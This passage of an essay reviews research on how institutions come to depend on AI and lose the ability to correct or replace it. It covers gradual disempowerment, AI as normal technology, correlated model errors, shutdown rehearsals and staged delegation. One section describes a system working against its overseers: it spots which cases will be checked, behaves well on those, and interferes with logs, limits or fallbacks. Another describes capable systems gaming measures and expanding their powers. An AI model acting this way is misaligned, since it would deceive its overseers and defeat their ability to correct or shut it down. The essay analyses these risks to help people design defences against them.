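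The argument depends on four premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The first is that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all work, including any new work that automation creates. The second is that competition will push firms and governments to use AI even when their leaders have doubts. The third is that institutions behave well in large part because they need people, rather than because of laws and habits that would outlast that need. The fourth is that the economy, culture and the state will fail to correct one another.

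Kulveit and colleagues defend the last premise with an example. If people lose their wages to AI, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone. But people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so solving the economic problem this way would worsen the political one. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the state.

In a comment on the paper on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that any of this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then presumably ask a capable AI adviser whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Jan Kulveit replied that this assumes individuals have more control than even powerful people have today, because leaders mostly do what their institutions reward. The Robodebt case lends some support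 to his view. Officials and ministers had good advice from human lawyers, and those who ignored or hid it were following their incentives.

The premise that institutions behave well because they need people's work is the hardest to test, because no country has ever run without its people's labour. Pensioners no longer work, yet in most democracies they vote in large numbers and receive substantial support from the state. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. These cases suggest that rights can outlast the need that helped to create them. But pensioners live among people whose work the state does need, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes wages.

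Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting what AI systems may decide or own, taxing AI revenue and strengthening democratic institutions. They expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may lose ground to one that doesn't. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

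### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise about substitution and expect change to be slow. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change the world. A system that can plan a hospital's budget perfectly has no power over that budget until somebody connects the system to the hospital's bank account. They would therefore put most of the effort into limiting what capable systems can access, and less into giving them good aims.

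In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the point when organisations change how they work. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, most of which ran on decades-old statistical techniques. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

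They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect the reviewer to start approving actions without checking them, or the firm to lose business to a less careful rival. Instead they would use audits, live monitoring, reversible actions, and automatic stops like those in stock markets. They also borrow the rule of "least privilege" from computer security, which gives each system only the access its task requires. They expect more and more people to work at specifying what AI should do and overseeing it as machines take over other tasks.

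The insurer in the earlier example had far too few reviewers, and it may or may not hire enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to pay for enough oversight because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their evidence includes self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that markets fail when the harm from poor safety falls on other people, and they want regulators to step in. They concede that regulation went badly with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Their optimism is therefore most convincing where mistakes are easy to trace and expensive for whoever runs the system. A crash harms a carmaker's business within days, for example, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless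 the customer appeals. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument.

Some later developments fit the slow timetable poorly. Claude went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about 15 months. Judges and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their courts or firms to redesign anything. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, suggests that the original essay stays popular mainly because people, including its critic, would like it to be true. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

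*At a glance* lists the essays in which Narayanan and Kapoor have extended their argument. One from June 2026 argues that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. That could be true even if AI writes most of the code. Another, from August, concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. The agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the finding may soon be out of date because models improve every few months. In July, Narayanan and Akash Kapur warned that AI companies might lock in their business customers, which is similar to the dependence discussed here.

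Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recommends resilience over restrictions on what companies can release. Resilience here means many ordinary measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to extraordinary measures: they tend to restrict people because of harms that have not happened, they burden people who are not directly responsible, and they bypass normal government. The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for its proposal, since a working fallback is a form of resilience and somebody has to pay for it.

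Kulveit and colleagues also describe slow change, so slowness is no answer to them unless institutions use the time to prepare.

### Institutions that forget how to judge

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think AI will leave institutions less able to prepare. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they argue that current AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. Courts, universities and newspapers adapt because the people in them argue, take intellectual risks and can challenge those above them. A young lawyer who writes a memorandum learns the subject and may ask her senior partner why the client's position makes sense. If a program writes the memorandum, the partner gets it sooner, but nobody asks him that question.

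Hartzog and Silbey call current AI a death sentence for such institutions, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Stock exchanges survived the automation of most trading, perhaps because bad work quickly shows up in prices and losses. The argument is more persuasive about a court or a newspaper, where people would have to rely on their own weakened judgement to notice the decline.

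*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives a historical example of power shifting without any change in formal rank. Emperors of the Tang dynasty in China used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs gradually began to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Niu expects AI tools that find, rank and summarise documents for officials to gain the same kind of influence.

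Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Their officials may have fixed more mistakes before anyone was hurt, or they may have dealt with them quietly, and a count of public failures can't distinguish the two. Niu proposes deliberately slowing some approvals and keeping a record that auditors can follow, including what evidence the official saw and what the software left out.

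Records help only if their readers can follow the reasoning. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. He distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. A Wisconsin court allowed judges to consult a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. The program was opaque because its maker claimed it was a trade secret, but anyone could have understood it if the company had published it. A far more capable system might be incomprehensible even to someone who had every line of its reasoning.

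Rost compares such a system with a central bank. Most legislators can't check the bank's models, but they can compare inflation with the target, question the governor and eventually replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But every check relies on the overseers' ability to judge the institution's performance, so all the checks weaken together if the overseers lose that ability entirely. Suppose three checks each miss half of all serious mistakes. If they miss them independently, one mistake in eight gets past all three, compared with one in two if they all miss the same half.

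He tests a hypothetical superintelligent system with limited constitutional powers against six requirements and finds that it fails four, for reasons that better engineering would not remove. Better institutions might fix two of these failures: the tendency of its powers to spread and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two are that citizens could not assess its reasons and could not effectively contest its decisions. He thinks these need new political theory.

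A critic could object that Rost applied requirements from democratic theory to a system defined as beyond human understanding, so it was bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test, which shows that the test can distinguish between systems. That defends the test, but it doesn't show that such a system will exist. Rost runs an organisation that studies how to govern highly capable AI, so he has an interest in the question. His most practical suggestion is to confine such a system to work whose results people can judge, even if they can't follow its reasoning. Controlling inflation would qualify, though a capable enough system might learn to influence the measure of inflation.

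### Reliable, faulty or working against its overseers

How much an institution can still do depends on the kind of system it relies on. The minister who checks 59 proposals disagrees with about three if the system is reliable and about 24 if it is faulty. If the system works against her and can tell which cases she will examine, it can propose what she wants in those and something else in the rest. She would then disagree with only about three, as she would with a reliable system, and conclude that it is reliable.

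Depending on a reliable system is often worthwhile, as it is with electricity, but an institution that does so can lose the ability to change direction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes the ability to reset those goals. The paper stresses that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a legislature rewrites the rules for a benefit, someone in the agency has to know the subject well enough to specify the change and test whether the system applies it. An agency without such people is stuck with the old policy even if the software works perfectly.

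A faulty system makes mistakes but doesn't hide them. A widely used system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Anyone who compared its predictions with patients' outcomes could discover the failure. Most institutional tools work against such faults, as long as people use those tools and can manage without the system while somebody repairs it.

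A system that works against its overseers defeats any check that relies on its cooperation, including its own reports and logs. Overseers need to set up barriers beforehand that hold whatever the system does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by such a system speculative. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and expect a system to show that it behaves well in less important work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Overseers can also examine a model's internals. But the weaknesses that outside reviewers found at OpenAI show that a company can't assume its own monitoring is reliable.

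| Tool | Reliable system | Faulty system | System working against its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laws or instructions | Work if staff can specify and test the change | Work, with errors | The system may only appear to comply |
| Checking a random sample | Confirms that the system works | Finds repeated errors but misses most rare ones | Works only if the system can't tell which cases people will check |
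| Appeals and courts | People seldom need them | Correct errors that somebody notices | Need evidence from outside the system |
| Limits enforced by separate software | Seldom apply | Stop extreme errors | Work if the system can't change or evade them |
| Switching the system off | Needs a fallback | Needs a fallback without the same fault | Needs a fallback the system can't interfere with |

### Ways to stay able to do without it

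Evidence about how to reduce dependence comes mostly from older technology, and little of it tests a whole institution that runs on AI.

An institution can buy from rival suppliers to protect itself if one raises its prices or withdraws. The US military gave itself six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that it had no replacement ready even though rivals were on the market. A second supplier is also of limited use for catching mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Rost's hope that several powerful systems could check one another therefore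 depends on their making different mistakes.

Rehearsing a shutdown shows whether a fallback works before anyone needs it. The shipping company Maersk had to find out with little warning in June 2017, when malware called NotPetya disabled its computers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff handled about 80% of the usual volume largely by hand while the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They could do this because they still knew the business. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had disconnected a server in Ghana before the attack, because that server held the only surviving copy of some essential network records, according to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). A rehearsal could have revealed that the other copies would all fail together.

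People also have to keep the right skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation usually did for them, such as tracking their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that an insurer's staff might lose the habit of judging claims long before they forget how to process them.

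The insurer could maintain that habit by having people decide 500 of its 10,000 daily claims from scratch, without seeing the system's answer. At ten minutes each, this would take about 12 employees. If the insurer chose the claims at random after the system had decided them, the system could not behave better on those claims, and the insurer could also use the staff's answers as an independent check. Twelve people could not replace the system in an emergency, but they could train others and would know which claims were urgent.

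Staged delegation gives a system a little authority at first, and more only when it has done well. Utah's prescription pilots work this way. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, by the research institute LawAI, proposes something similar for the US government, which would need Congress's approval before using AI for certain high-risk purposes. LawAI argues that legislators can't foresee every design choice that matters, and that it would be unwise to trust the executive to make all of those choices responsibly.

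Delegating authority in stages is better at catching a faulty system than one that behaves well until it has enough authority to do harm. The stages also tend to increase a system's authority rather than reduce it. Rost describes how a successful system's powers could grow because legislators vote to extend them, because it exceeds its mandate in a crisis and they approve afterwards, or because nobody can say exactly where its task ends. Each extension may be sensible given how well the system has performed. A legislature could resist this by letting every delegation expire after, say, two years, and renewing it only if the agency has recently run its essential services for a day without the system. Officials who wanted to delegate more would then have to show beforehand that they could take the work back.
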